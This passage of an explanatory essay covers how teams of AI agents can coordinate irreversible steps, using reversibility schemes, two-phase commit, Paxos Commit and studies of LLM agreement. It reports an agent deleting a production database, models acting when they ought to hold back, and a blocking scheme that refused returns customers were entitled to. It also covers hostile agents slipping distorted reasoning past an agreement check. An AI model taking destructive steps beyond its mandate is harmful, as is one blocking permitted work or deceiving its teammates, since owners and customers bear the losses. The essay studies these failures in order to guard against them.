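The schemes disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, because the sender can still make the result acceptable by sending a correction. That is reasonable when the email only gave the wrong restaurant for a dinner. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate message to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored copy, because the recipients may already have read it. Their stricter view is safer for the records move. If the notice counted as compensable, the mailing firm could send it before the pivot, and customers might act on news of a move that never took place.

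Researchers also disagree about whether creating a file can be exactly reversed. Zhai and colleagues treat it as exactly reversible, since one can delete the file. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent or its owner must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A new file that a customer has already downloaded fails the last condition.

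These schemes record only one of the two properties that determine the safe order. They omit whether a step is certain to succeed if repeated, so they do not distinguish a pivot from an irreversible but retriable step, such as the email to customers. Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" only for actions that change nothing, but the word usually describes any action that has the same effect whether it is done once or several times. The usual meaning is the one that matters after the pivot.

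### What the tests of these schemes found

Zhai and colleagues tested their scheme on simulated tasks, such as planning an event, in which the user asked partway through for something that conflicted with a step already taken. Their method returns to just before the earliest conflicting step, compensates and continues. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, it scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, about the same as starting again (3.17), but discarded only 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again. Carrying on with the new instructions without compensating scored 2.78. The method's lead over carrying on was 0.29 points with DeepSeek-V3, 0.18 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.03 with GPT-4o-mini, so compensation added little when the model was weak at replanning.

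They also prove that if an irreversible step conflicts with the new request, no method can satisfy the request in full. This follows almost directly from their definition of irreversible. In practice, a better model won't help, but a better tool might, such as one that allows cancellation or delay.

Kang and colleagues score each step needed to reverse an action between 0 and 1, and rate the whole reversal by its lowest-scoring step. Their software blocks the action if that rating is below 0.8. They tested this on six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms firm. Blocking raised the average task score in eight of the 18 pairings of model and business. At the airline, it raised the scores of four models by 0.11 to 0.18 points, but at the shop it lowered the scores of five. There it mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may have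 been entitled to request.

Even the improvement at the airline may come mostly from general caution rather than from the classification. When the researchers removed every tier except exact reversal, the software blocked nearly every change to a booking, because no airline action had an exact reversal. The score still rose by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full scheme in the same set of tests. A rule that blocks every irreversible action is also too strict for a team, since it would prevent the records move in any order.

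Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools and rated 115 (21%) as irreversible. One of them then reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, mostly by approving its suggestions. Of the 148 new ratings, 75 matched the original, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The sample included all 31 tools originally rated as exactly restorable, but the review gave only two tools that rating. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could repair it. The review was not an independent check, but it suggests that people who know a scheme well can still disagree about how to apply it, and that first judgments tend to be too optimistic.

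Labels from toolmakers cannot replace independent classification. Waghmare and Sufi could compare makers' labels with their own classes for 481 tools, and found that 118 differed. For 20 tools, relying on the maker's label would have let an agent act without the approval that the researchers' classes required.

The researchers also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where their software would have stopped to ask for approval. It would have stopped all 29 attacks in which they could identify the harmful action, while a simple rule that asks before every change would have stopped 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the software would have asked 1,904 times, only nine more than the simple rule. All 11 additional catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak of data that the agent had read earlier, because a request that appears only to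 read something can disclose data irreversibly.

A tool's name is often not enough to determine whether its action can be undone. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing unsaved text in a simple form and then reopened it, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three browsers. A deleted file can be restored if a complete backup exists elsewhere and the owner can use it, but not if the same command also deletes the backup.

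Misjudging whether a step can be undone can put a whole business at risk. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, which held the live data its service ran on. An agent that wrongly expects to be able to restore a database may treat deleting it as an ordinary early step, when it is a pivot that nobody has voted on. Mistaking a reversible step for an irreversible one usually leads only to an unnecessary request for approval or a longer wait. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats any tool call it does not recognise as irreversible. A team should do the same with any step whose reversal nobody has tested.

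## How two-phase commit turns votes into a joint decision

Once a team knows which of its steps are irreversible, it needs a procedure for deciding whether to take them. The most common one is two-phase commit. According to UC San Diego's lecture slides *Atomic Commit* (2009), IBM first designed it in 1971 for Italy's social security department. In the first phase the coordinator asks every participant to vote, and in the second it announces the decision. The messages are simple, but the coordinator or any participant may crash at any moment, so the difficulty lies in what each must record before sending one.

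### The messages and the records

*Distributed Recovery* gives the protocol in full. The coordinator and each participant keep a log on storage that survives a crash.

1. The coordinator writes a start record that names the participants, and asks each of them to prepare and vote.
2. A willing participant prepares its step, so that it can later either complete it or drop it. It writes a yes record in its log and only then sends its yes. An unwilling participant sends a no, drops its step and is finished.
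3. The coordinator collects the votes. If they are all yes, and the coordinator has no objection of its own, it writes a commit record. Otherwise it writes an abort record.
4. The coordinator announces the decision to every participant that voted yes.
5. Each of these participants records the decision and carries it out.
6. Each then sends an acknowledgement. Once the coordinator has received them all, it may delete its records.

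The team has committed as soon as the commit record is safely stored, even if no participant has heard about it yet.

A participant has to record its yes before sending it. Suppose the deletion agent sent its yes and crashed before recording it. After a restart, it would find no record of its vote, conclude that it could still refuse, and cancel the erasure. Meanwhile, the coordinator might have counted the yes and committed.

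The coordinator has to record a commit in its log before announcing it. If it told the payment agent to go ahead and then crashed before recording the decision, it would find no decision in its log when it restarted, and would abort. The company would then have paid for a move that the other agents had called off. The coordinator doesn't have to record an abort before announcing it, because it aborts anyway if it restarts and finds no decision.

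| What a program finds in its log after a restart | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Participant: no yes record | Abort alone. It has promised nothing. |
| Participant: a yes record but no decision | Ask for the decision and wait. It is in doubt. |
| Coordinator: a start record but no decision | Abort. Nobody can have committed. |
| Either: a commit or abort record | Carry out the decision. |

The acknowledgements matter because a participant that was down during the announcement will ask for the decision when it returns. Somebody must keep a record of the decision until every participant has acknowledged it.

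With three participants, the protocol takes nine messages and three acknowledgements. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) saves one message by letting the first participant report that it is ready without being asked. The paper also counts two writes to storage that delay the decision when all the participants prepare at the same time. Such delays hardly matter for agents that take minutes to decide, though they do for a database that handles thousands of transactions a second.

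### Three runs of the records move

Suppose an ordinary program at the company acts as coordinator. The three agents prepare as before, with a card hold, a scheduled erasure and a queued email. They can prepare at the same time because each step is reversible. Assume for now that the hold guarantees the fee.

In the first run, everyone votes yes. The coordinator writes its commit record and announces the decision. The fee, the erasure and the email then follow in the safe order. If the mailing firm's system is down when the announcement goes out, the customers get their email late, but the decision stands. When the system restarts, it finds its yes record, queries the coordinator for the decision and sends the email.

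In the second run, the deletion agent discovers that a court has ordered the old host to preserve some of the records. It votes no and can forget about the move immediately. The coordinator writes an abort record and tells the other two agents, so the payment agent releases the hold and the notice agent removes the email from the queue. The protocol would work the same way if the deletion agent had given no reason, but the company would not know whether to try again.

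In the third run, the payment and deletion agents vote yes and the notice agent sends nothing. When the time limit passes, the coordinator writes an abort record and sends the decision to the two agents that voted.

### Why silence before a vote can count as a no

Raynal and Singhal, in *Mastering Agreement Problems in Distributed Systems*, treat a failed participant as if it had voted no. The coordinator can't tell whether the notice agent has failed, never received the request, is still deciding, or voted yes in a message that got lost. It doesn't need to know, because nobody can have committed in any of these cases. Only the coordinator can write the commit record, and it has not done so.

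If the notice agent has not voted, it has promised nothing, and a late yes gets an abort in reply. If its yes was lost, it is waiting for a decision and has agreed to accept either a commit or an abort. A time limit that is too short can therefore cause an unnecessary abort, but never a partial outcome, so the rule suits agents whose response times have no known bound. Gray and Lamport point out that agreement in such a protocol does not depend on timing, although progress may.

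The rule assumes that a silent agent has done nothing irreversible. If the notice agent sent the email, then crashed before voting, the coordinator would abort a move that customers had already been told about. A gate, which is software that holds the email until the coordinator decides, prevents this.

The rule also stops applying once an agent has voted yes. The agent can then no longer treat the coordinator's silence as an abort, and it may have to wait until the coordinator is reachable again.

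### What a participant gives up by voting yes

A participant may abort on its own at any time before it votes yes, for any reason or none. Once it has voted yes, it may neither abort nor go ahead until it learns the decision. In return, it is guaranteed that the team will commit only if every other participant has also voted yes.

The coordinator has the advantage of never being in doubt about the outcome, because it votes last and decides at the same moment. If the company runs the coordinator, it can back out until it writes the commit record, whereas the old host gave up that right when it voted yes. The old host may reasonably ask for a neutral coordinator, like the escrow officer in a house sale.

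An agent may also discover a reason to refuse while it is in doubt. It can then ask the coordinator to abort, but the coordinator may decline or may already have committed. An agent should therefore finish its checks, including any dry run, before it votes.

### What has to stand behind a yes

An agent should vote yes only if it will still be able to do its part after a crash or a day's wait. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, a process that votes yes must durably store everything it needs to carry out its vote. For an AI agent, that means storing the finished tool call, including the exact recipient, the amount and a number that identifies duplicates, because a model that had to write the call again after a restart might write a different one.

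Storing data can't keep money in an account or a seat free on an aeroplane, so somebody has to set them aside. An airline can reserve the seat. A seller can sign the deed to a house in advance and leave it with a lawyer, who hands it over only when the buyer's money arrives. A signed instruction held this way works for many legal steps because the signer doesn't have to do anything further.

For card payments, the bank sets the money aside. According to Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method*, authorising an online payment guarantees the amount, usually for seven days. If the merchant hasn't collected the money by then, the hold ends and the money becomes available again. On Stripe, a Visa hold lasts seven days if the customer starts the payment, but only four days and 18 hours if the merchant does. Which limit applies depends on signs that the cardholder took part, so a company whose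 agent pays by itself should check.

A hold may also remain in place after an abort. Mollie's *Place a hold for a payment* says that the card issuer decides whether and when to release the money early. So the company would lose no money by aborting the move, but it might be unable to use the held amount for some days.

Some services offer no way to prepare. Stripe cannot place holds on bank debits through the American ACH system or Europe's SEPA Direct Debit, or on payments through iDEAL, a Dutch bank-transfer service. A payment agent using one of these could not guarantee its yes vote unless the company first paid the fee into an escrow account. Email is only slightly better. The mailing firm can queue a message, but it cannot ensure that the customers' mail servers will accept it. The deletion agent can back its yes vote only with what the old host chooses to build, such as a scheduled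 job that the host's staff have already approved.

A team can include one participant that cannot prepare if that participant acts last. The coordinator first gets a yes from everyone else, then asks this participant to act. That action is the pivot, and the coordinator treats its success as the decision to commit.

The company could treat the fee this way if it did not fully trust the card hold. The new host would try to collect the fee while the erasure and the email were still waiting, and the coordinator would write its commit record once the money had arrived. After a restart, a coordinator that found a start record but no decision could no longer simply abort, because it would first have to ask the new host whether the fee had been paid.

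### Promises with an expiry date

Two-phase commit sets no time limit on a yes vote, but most real reservations expire. In *Atomic Distributed Transactions*, Pardon and Pautasso (2014) build a time limit into Try-Confirm/Cancel, a protocol for web services. Their example is a journey with two connecting flights on different airlines.

In the "try" step, the traveller's software reserves a seat with each airline and receives a link and an expiry time for each reservation. If both reservations succeed, a coordinator uses the links to confirm them. If the second airline has no seats, the software cancels the first reservation. An airline that receives no confirmation before the expiry time cancels the reservation itself. Confirming twice has the same effect as confirming once, so a coordinator that crashes halfway can start again from the first link.

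The airlines do not need to know about each other or that their reservations are part of a larger transaction, so the pattern suits firms that share little beyond a booking service. Oracle's *Try-Confirm/Cancel Transaction Protocol* describes a commercial version.

The expiry time means that no airline has to wait indefinitely, but it weakens the all-or-nothing guarantee. If the coordinator confirms the first flight just before the deadline and the second just after it, the traveller has paid for only one of the two flights. Pardon and Pautasso accept that a person must then resolve the problem. Their coordinator can reduce the risk by refusing to confirm when a reservation is about to expire. It also reports whether all the reservations have expired, which is harmless, or only some.

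In the records move, the earliest expiry sets the timetable. If the payment agent places a hold of four days and 18 hours at noon on Monday, the hold ends at 6 a.m. on Saturday. Requiring the team to commit by noon on Friday would leave the new host 18 hours to collect the payment. A scheduled erasure that expires must lapse without erasing anything.

### What a language model's yes is worth

The protocol assumes that a participant that has voted yes will give the same answer if asked again. A database does so by reading the answer from its log. A language model may answer differently the second time, either because it generates text partly at random or because it has received new information.

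*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models change an answer after reading another model's solution. It paired Llama 3.1-8B, a small model, with the stronger DeepSeek-R1. On 100 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama changed 64 answers and its score rose from 43% to 79%, while DeepSeek-R1 changed one answer. On 90 attempts at competition mathematics, Llama changed 70 answers and DeepSeek-R1 changed ten. Changing an answer can be good in a quiz, but in two-phase commit a participant that changes its answer after voting yes breaks its promise.

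In the Aegean system, a coordinator sends the agents' answers round the group, collects revised ones, and accepts an answer only when enough agents have given it for several rounds in a row. With three agents, two of which had to agree, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 85% when agreement had to last one round and about 98% when it had to last two. Requiring more rounds did not improve accuracy further. Because Aegean stops once agreement has lasted, it was 1.2 to 20 times faster than a system that ran a fixed number of rounds, and its accuracy stayed within 2.5% of that system's.

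Ruan and colleagues also prove that the answers never get worse, but the proof assumes that an agent that has read several solutions will produce one at least as good as the best of them. Their own results contradict this assumption. On the competition problems, Llama scored 54.4% after reading solutions from a model that had scored 70%. The two-round rule is therefore a useful filter, but it doesn't guarantee that answers won't get worse.

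A majority is also the wrong test for joint action. Two agents can settle a mathematics answer over a third's objection, but the company and the mailing firm cannot erase the old host's copy if the old host refuses. A team can still borrow the practice of asking more than once. Before an agent votes, its software can ask the model twice, each time in a fresh context, and send a yes only if both answers are yes. This catches inconsistent answers, but not a mistake the model makes every time. Once the software has recorded the yes, it should stop asking.

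### Leaving the agreement to the models

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether models can reach agreement by talking. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50 and had no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round it proposed a number with a short reason, read everyone else's proposals and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if all its members then held the same number and one of them had started with it.

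In 600 runs without a hostile agent, 41.6% of the groups succeeded. The rate was 67.4% with Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, and 15.8% with Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6% for groups of four to 33.3% for groups of 16. Telling the agents that some of the others might be malicious lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were. Failed groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a wrong number. When the researchers added one to four hostile agents to a group of eight honest ones, agreement became even rarer, again because the groups stalled.

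These were small models from a single family, and current ones may do much better. But when no agents are hostile, a few lines of code can solve the task in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed. Since this rule always works in that case, it would be a better choice than even a model that succeeded 99% of the time.

The failures would also have different consequences in a commit protocol. A group that runs out of time before anyone has promised anything can safely abort. But if the three agents in the records move left a conversation with different ideas of what they had decided, some would act and others would not.

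### Whether to compare reasons as well as votes

Participants can vote yes and mean different things. The deletion agent might think "the old copy" excludes backups, while the notice agent is about to tell customers that nothing remains. The coordinator should therefore probably check that the agents agree on what their votes mean.

In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu and Ounis (2026) tested this idea. Ten GPT-4o mini agents, two of them hostile, judged whether the evidence supported, refuted or was insufficient to decide each of 50 climate claims. A program with fixed rules then either committed to a verdict or aborted. One version counted only the verdicts, while the other also measured how similar the agents' written reasons were.

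Comparing reasons did not let the program commit more often. When both versions were strict enough that the two hostile agents could not swing the result, the versions committed on exactly the same claims. Each committed on 72% of claims when the hostile agents wrote without seeing the other answers and 64% when they could read them first. Xu and Ounis prove that this had to happen, because any group large enough to pass the stricter test on reasons also passes the test on verdicts.

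The comparison also failed to catch bad reasoning. In an earlier version of the paper, the hostile agents almost always gave a different verdict from the honest ones, so they hardly tested the comparison. In a new trial of 40 attacks, the hostile agents gave the same verdict as the honest majority but supported it with distorted reasoning. Between 70% and 100% of these attacks got through, depending on the type. The honest agents worded their reasons so differently that the distorted ones did not stand out. A stricter output format reduced the differences between honest agents twentyfold and did not bring the attacks any closer to them, but this result comes from a pilot with only eight claims.

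For the records move, this suggests that a vote should be a form with fixed fields. The deletion agent would list the files it will erase, say whether they include backups, and give the latest time for the erasure. The notice agent would enter what its email says about each point. An ordinary program can compare these fields exactly, but not two paragraphs of explanation.

### The case for keeping votes and decisions in code

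These results favour having the model decide only whether its agent should agree, and leaving everything else to ordinary software. The software checks that the hold exists, records the yes vote and sends it. It uses its log to answer later questions about the vote. When the decision to commit arrives, it makes the stored tool call without running the model again.

The main reason is that the rules of two-phase commit concern order and memory. A participant must write before it sends, must not vote twice, and must remember its promise after a restart. Programs follow these rules reliably, and engineers can test them for every possible crash. Models may follow them nearly always, but the task doesn't need their judgement, so using them would risk occasional errors for no benefit. Another reason is reproducibility. When Xu and Ounis recomputed their numerical measure of meaning, the results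 differed by up to 0.00000036. That difference is negligible for most purposes, but too large if several firms must each derive and sign an identical record.

Code also has weaknesses. Xu and Ounis found that two hostile agents could exploit the tie-breaking rule in their program. On one claim, the honest agents split five to three, and the hostile agents joined the minority to produce a tie. The program broke ties in a fixed order that happened to favour the minority's verdict, so it certified that verdict. Requiring a lead of at least one vote prevented this and reduced the share of claims on which the program committed from 90% to 88%. Two-phase commit has no ties because a single no vote aborts the action, but anyone who can read a program's rules can look for similar weaknesses.

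Recording a yes vote also does not improve the judgement behind it. Liu and colleagues found that models often go ahead when they should hold back, and software would record their mistaken yes votes the same way as their sound ones.

The software will send the stored call even if the model would now refuse to make it. This is a more principled objection, but the agent gave up its right to refuse when it voted yes, and the other firms relied on that vote. The software can reduce this problem by passing any new objection from the model to the coordinator, which can still abort if it has not decided. The company cannot inspect the old host's software, so it cannot tell whether the deletion agent's yes is backed by a program or only by a model that may change its mind.

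### Separate messages for refusing and failing

Software that keeps track of promises needs messages that distinguish them from refusals and failures. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, defined such messages long before agents ran on language models. Under its protocol for requests, an agent answers "agree" or "refuse". If it agrees, it must later send either a report that the work is done or a "failure" message. The protocol has no message for refusing after agreeing. In A2A, by contrast, an agent can mark a task "rejected" at any stage.

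An agent that replies "agree" under FIPA still promises less than one that votes yes in two-phase commit. The FIPA agent starts the work without waiting for the others' answers, so a team whose members had all agreed could end up with only some of the steps done.

An agent may also agree and then send nothing. Foojay's *When an agent dies after saying yes* (2026) describes a manager program that gives each job, such as turning a PDF into text, to the worker with the shortest time estimate. Once it has the job, a worker may reply only with a result or a failure, but a crashed worker sends neither. If no reply arrives within twice the estimated time plus 30 seconds, the manager offers the job to the workers again. It keeps the deadline in a database so the deadline survives if the manager crashes. Each attempt has a number, and the manager ignores results from attempts it has given up on.

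Giving a late worker's job to another worker is safe for PDF conversion because converting a PDF twice does no harm. The attempt number lets the manager discard a late result, but it cannot undo what the late worker did. If the payment agent stopped responding after a commit and the company gave the job to a substitute, both might pay. The substitute must therefore reuse the original payment number instead of creating its own.

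## What the impossibility results show about waiting

An agent that has voted yes must wait for the decision, and if the coordinator has crashed, nobody can say for how long. Several famous theorems bear on whether a better protocol could spare it the wait. People often quote them as if each one proved that computers cannot agree, but they concern three different demands:

- Everyone acts at the same moment.
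- Everyone who decides reaches the same decision in the end, however long that takes.
- No working participant ever has to wait for a crashed machine or a broken connection to recover.

Moving the records requires the shared decision, but the fee, the erasure and the email don't have to happen at the same moment. The company would like to avoid the waiting if it can.

### Acting at the same moment

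Gray's 1978 notes on database systems contain a puzzle now called the Two Generals problem. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have not agreed on a plan and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

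Suppose General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn. A can't be sure the message arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. Now B can't be sure the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to acknowledge that as well.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) proves that no number of messages is enough. If a plan worked after a certain number of deliveries, the general who sent the last message would attack without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it got lost. Since the generals always attack together, the other general would then attack without having received it, so the plan would work with one message fewer. Repeating the argument removes every message, but without any messages B would never have heard of the attack. So no plan works, even if every message is delivered.

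Halpern and Moses explain the result through common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack, but each delivered message adds only one of these levels.

Uncertain delivery times can prevent common knowledge even when no messages are lost. Suppose that every message arrives either instantly or after exactly one second, and that the two sides have no shared clock. The sender must wait a second to be sure that the message has arrived. The recipient doesn't know which delay occurred, so it must wait a second after receiving the message to be sure that the sender is sure. Each further level of "the sender knows that the recipient knows" takes another second, and common knowledge needs infinitely many levels, so the two sides never reach it.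 With a shared clock, the message can include the time it was sent. Both sides then know when the second is over, and the message becomes common knowledge at that point.

The theorem rules out only guaranteed coordination. Halpern and Moses note that if messages are likely enough to arrive, the generals can easily arrange for the second attack to follow the first with high probability.

### Reaching the same decision in the end

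Halpern and Moses prove that if messages can stay lost forever, the generals cannot guarantee that when one attacks, the other eventually will too, even if they don't have to attack at the same moment. The generals can guarantee this if every message is certain to arrive eventually, even with no limit on the delay.

Two-phase commit relies on that second case. It doesn't require a known limit on how long the last participant waits for the decision, but repairs must eventually let the coordinator's message through. This is why the textbook conditions for a commit protocol guarantee a decision for every participant only if the failures end.

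The protocol also lets a participant in doubt put off its decision, which the generals cannot do. A general who has heard nothing by dawn has to attack or stay in camp, and staying in camp is a decision. A participant that waits never contradicts the others. But if the connection never recovers, the deletion agent waits forever while the new host keeps the fee. The company then has one of the bad outcomes, even though no two members have made different decisions.

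### A participant in doubt

Suppose all three agents have voted yes, the coordinator's machine then fails, and the deletion agent hears nothing. If the coordinator had committed and told the payment agent to go ahead, then backing out would mean that the company has paid for a move while the old host still has its data. If the coordinator had aborted, perhaps because the notice agent's vote reached it too late, then going ahead would erase the only copy that will survive the week. The deletion agent can't tell which happened, so it can neither go ahead nor back out safely.

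A participant waiting for the decision can ask the others. Any participant that has received the decision can pass it on, and any that has not voted can vote no, which forces an abort. But if all of them have voted yes and none has heard back, they are all in doubt. A crashed participant makes this worse, because it may have received a commit and acted on it before crashing. Raynal and Singhal conclude that crashes can leave working participants unable to proceed.

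*Method for Distributed Transaction Commit and Recovery* (Mohan, Strong and Finkelstein, 1983) calls a protocol blocking if a process that has agreed to commit, and then notices that its coordinator has failed, must wait until it can reach the coordinator again. While it waits, a database may keep data locked and hold up unrelated work. In the records move, time keeps running on both the card hold and the new host's one-week deadline.

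### Three-phase commit and network partitions

In the early 1980s Dale Skeen worked out when a protocol can avoid blocking. The trouble with two-phase commit is that one participant may already have committed while another does not yet know whether every vote was yes. Skeen's three-phase commit prevents this with an extra round of messages:

1. The coordinator collects the votes as before and aborts if any of them is no.
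2. If every vote is yes, it sends each participant a "pre-commit" message, which tells it so. The participants acknowledge this but do not act yet.
3. Once the working participants have acknowledged, the coordinator tells them to commit.

If the coordinator crashes, the surviving participants check whether any of them received the pre-commit message. If one did, every vote was yes and they can commit. If none did, nobody can have committed yet, so they can abort. Either way, they don't have to wait for the coordinator to return.

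The protocol assumes that a silent participant has crashed. Suppose the coordinator sends its pre-commit message to the payment agent, and a network fault then cuts both of them off from the other two agents. The coordinator concludes that the deletion and notice agents have crashed, so it commits and the new host takes the fee. The other two conclude that the coordinator and the payment agent have crashed, and they abort because neither has the pre-commit message. Two-phase commit would have kept them waiting but would not have split the team. Messages that are merely slow can cause the same split.

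A partition is a fault that divides a network into groups that can't reach each other. Skeen and Michael Stonebraker proved in 1983 that no protocol can avoid blocking when a partition destroys messages in transit. The argument resembles the one about the generals. Suppose that both sides of a partition always reach a decision and never disagree. Take a run in which every vote is yes, and number the messages that cross between the sides.

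If the partition comes before the first of these messages arrives, both sides must abort, because neither knows how the other voted. The side that sent a given message can't tell whether the partition came just before or just after the message arrived, so it decides the same way in both cases, and the other side has to match it. One more delivery therefore never changes the decision. The team aborts however late the partition comes, and by the same reasoning it aborts even if every message arrives. This contradicts the requirement that a commit protocol commit when every vote is yes and nothing fails.

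Three-phase commit also adds a round trip to every run, even though nothing fails in the great majority of them. In *FLAC*, Pan, Chee and colleagues (2023) judge that this delay often outweighs the benefit. Their software monitors failures and switches between three protocols, one designed for no failures, one for crashes only, and one for crashes and delays. It raised throughput to as much as 2.22 times that of existing protocols. Participants never reach different decisions, but a job can still block if conditions are worse than the chosen protocol was designed for.

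Gray and Lamport also object to the usual repairs of two-phase commit, which appoint a new coordinator when the old one fails. They say the classic textbook account doesn't explain what a participant should do when two machines both claim to be the coordinator, and preventing this is as hard as the commit problem itself.

### The Fischer, Lynch and Paterson theorem

Even without partitions or lost messages, waiting can be unavoidable. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved this in 1985 for consensus, a problem in which several processes each propose a value and must agree on one of the proposals. Their theorem has three premises:

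- The system is asynchronous, so delays have no limit, although every message does arrive.
- The protocol is deterministic, so a process that receives the same messages in the same order always does the same thing.
- At least one process may crash without warning.

Under these premises, no protocol that always keeps the processes in agreement can guarantee that the working ones will ever decide.

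The proof tracks when the outcome becomes fixed. Lynch and Sastry (2015), in *Consensus using Asynchronous Failure Detectors*, call a run bivalent, roughly, while it can still end in either decision, and univalent once only one remains possible. The first step is to show that some starting position is bivalent. The starting positions can be lined up from "everyone proposes abort" to "everyone proposes commit", changing one process's proposal at a time. If every position had a fixed outcome, two neighbours in the line would have different outcomes. But if the process whose proposal differs between them crashed at the start, the others could not tell the two positions apart and would decide the same way in both, which is a contradiction.

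The second step shows that an unlucky order of deliveries can keep the outcome open. Suppose the outcome was still open but the next delivery had to settle it. The result would then depend on what one particular process received first. If that process stopped responding, the others would have to decide without it, because it might have crashed. But it might only be slow, and it might already have taken the step that settles the outcome the other way. A protocol that always decides and never reaches conflicting decisions therefore can't contain such a point. So some order of deliveries always leaves the outcome open a little longer, and this can go on forever.

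The theorem relies on a sequence of message deliveries unlucky enough to keep a protocol undecided indefinitely, so agreement need not be rare. The impossibility also disappears when a premise changes. Consensus is possible if delays have a limit that nobody knows, or if processes can toss coins. It is also possible with a failure detector, a component that reports which processes seem to have crashed, even if the detector is sometimes wrong at first.

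### Why commit differs from consensus

A coordinator might seem to need only a good consensus protocol, with "commit" and "abort" as the two values. But the two problems permit different decisions. Charron-Bost, in *Reductions in Distributed Computing*, defines both exactly:

| Votes or proposals | Crashes | Consensus may choose | Commit may choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| All yes | None | Commit | Commit |
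| All yes | At least one | Commit | Commit or abort |
| Some yes, some no | Any number | Either | Abort |
| All no | Any number | Abort | Abort |

Processes can reach consensus without a slow member, because any proposed value is acceptable. But a team can't commit until it has heard from every agent, because a single no vote forces an abort. It also can't abort if every vote was yes, unless something actually failed. One agent's silence is therefore not enough reason to commit or to abort.

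Rachid Guerraoui proved in 1995 that non-blocking commit is impossible in an asynchronous system where even one participant may crash, even if the participants have a failure detector that can be wrong. Suppose the payment and deletion agents have voted yes and the notice agent crashes before it sends anything. The other two must eventually decide. They can't commit, because the missing vote might have been a no, so they abort, say after an hour. Now suppose the notice agent is healthy and has voted yes, but its messages take two hours. For the first hour, the other two receive the same information as before, including a report, this time mistaken, that the notice agent has crashed. They therefore abort again, which breaks the rule that they must commit when every vote is yes and nothing fails.

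The result surprised Brooker (2014), who had assumed that no problem of this kind was harder than consensus. Coin tosses do not help here either, because the first hour still looks the same.

Guerraoui's remedy was to weaken one condition. *Cross-Chain Payment Protocols with Success Guarantees* (van Glabbeek, Gramoli and Tholoniat, 2019) gives both versions. The original requires a commit if all participants vote yes and there is no failure. The weaker one requires a commit only if all vote yes and nobody ever suspects a participant of having failed. A team can meet the weaker condition with any consensus protocol. Each participant sends its vote to all the others, then proposes "commit" if it has received a yes from everyone, or "abort" if it has seen a no or suspects somebody. The consensus protocol picks one of the proposals.

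The rule that counts silence before a vote as a no also belongs to the weaker version, because it can abort a move that every agent was willing to complete.

However, whether commit is harder than consensus depends on how many crashes the system has to survive. Charron-Bost asks whether a protocol could use a black box that solves one problem to solve the other. If the system has to survive only one crash, a commit box is enough to solve consensus, but a consensus box is not enough to solve commit. If it has to survive more, neither box is enough to solve the other problem. Part of the reason is that a commit box may return "abort" in every run with a crash, which doesn't help the survivors choose between their proposals.

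According to Guerraoui's *Non-blocking atomic commit in asynchronous distributed systems*, the original version requires that participants can learn, without false alarms, that one of them has crashed. They don't need to know which one. Together with an ordinary, fallible failure detector, this is enough if a majority of the participants work correctly. False alarms are hard to rule out when agents' replies have no time limit.

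A known time limit removes the impossibility but does not make every decision fast. Dutta, Guerraoui and Pochon show in *Fast Non-Blocking Atomic Commit* that if three or more participants may crash, no protocol can both abort as early as possible after a no vote and commit as early as possible when everyone votes yes and no one crashes.

### How Paxos Commit replaces the single coordinator

Two-phase commit can block because it keeps the decision in one place. Paxos Commit uses Lamport's consensus algorithm, Paxos, to keep the record on several machines, and it needs only a majority of them. Gray and Lamport published it in 2006, after a first report in 2004.

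The machines that keep the record are called acceptors. With 2*F* + 1 of them, the protocol keeps working when *F* have failed, so three acceptors tolerate one failure. One machine acts as leader and can hand over to another. The acceptors do not vote on whether to commit. They only settle, separately for each participant, what its vote was:

1. Each participant sends its yes or no to the acceptors, which write it down and report to the leader.
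2. Once a majority of the acceptors has recorded the same vote from a participant, that vote is final.
3. If a participant's vote doesn't become final in time, the leader starts a new attempt with a higher number. It asks a majority of the acceptors what they have recorded, and they promise to ignore lower-numbered attempts from then on.
4. If any of them has recorded a vote, the leader must put forward that vote, taking the one from the latest attempt if there are several. If none has, the leader puts forward an abort for that participant.
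5. The team commits if every participant's final vote is yes, and aborts otherwise.

The method works because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. Suppose acceptors A and B have recorded the deletion agent's yes when A crashes, which also stops the leader. A new leader queries B and C. B returns the yes, so the new leader must keep it. If only A had recorded the yes, B and C would have had nothing to return, and the new leader could safely have counted the agent's vote as an abort. By the time A came back with its old yes, the majority would already have decided. Even two machines acting as leader at once cannot produce different decisions, although they may delay a decision.

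The theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson still applies, so Paxos Commit can't always guarantee a decision. It does guarantee one if a single leader and a majority of the acceptors keep working and communicating for long enough. Gray and Lamport also avoid Guerraoui's impossibility result, because they require a commit only when every message arrives within a known time. They say typical systems couldn't meet the stricter definition anyway, because such systems have to tolerate an occasional long delay.

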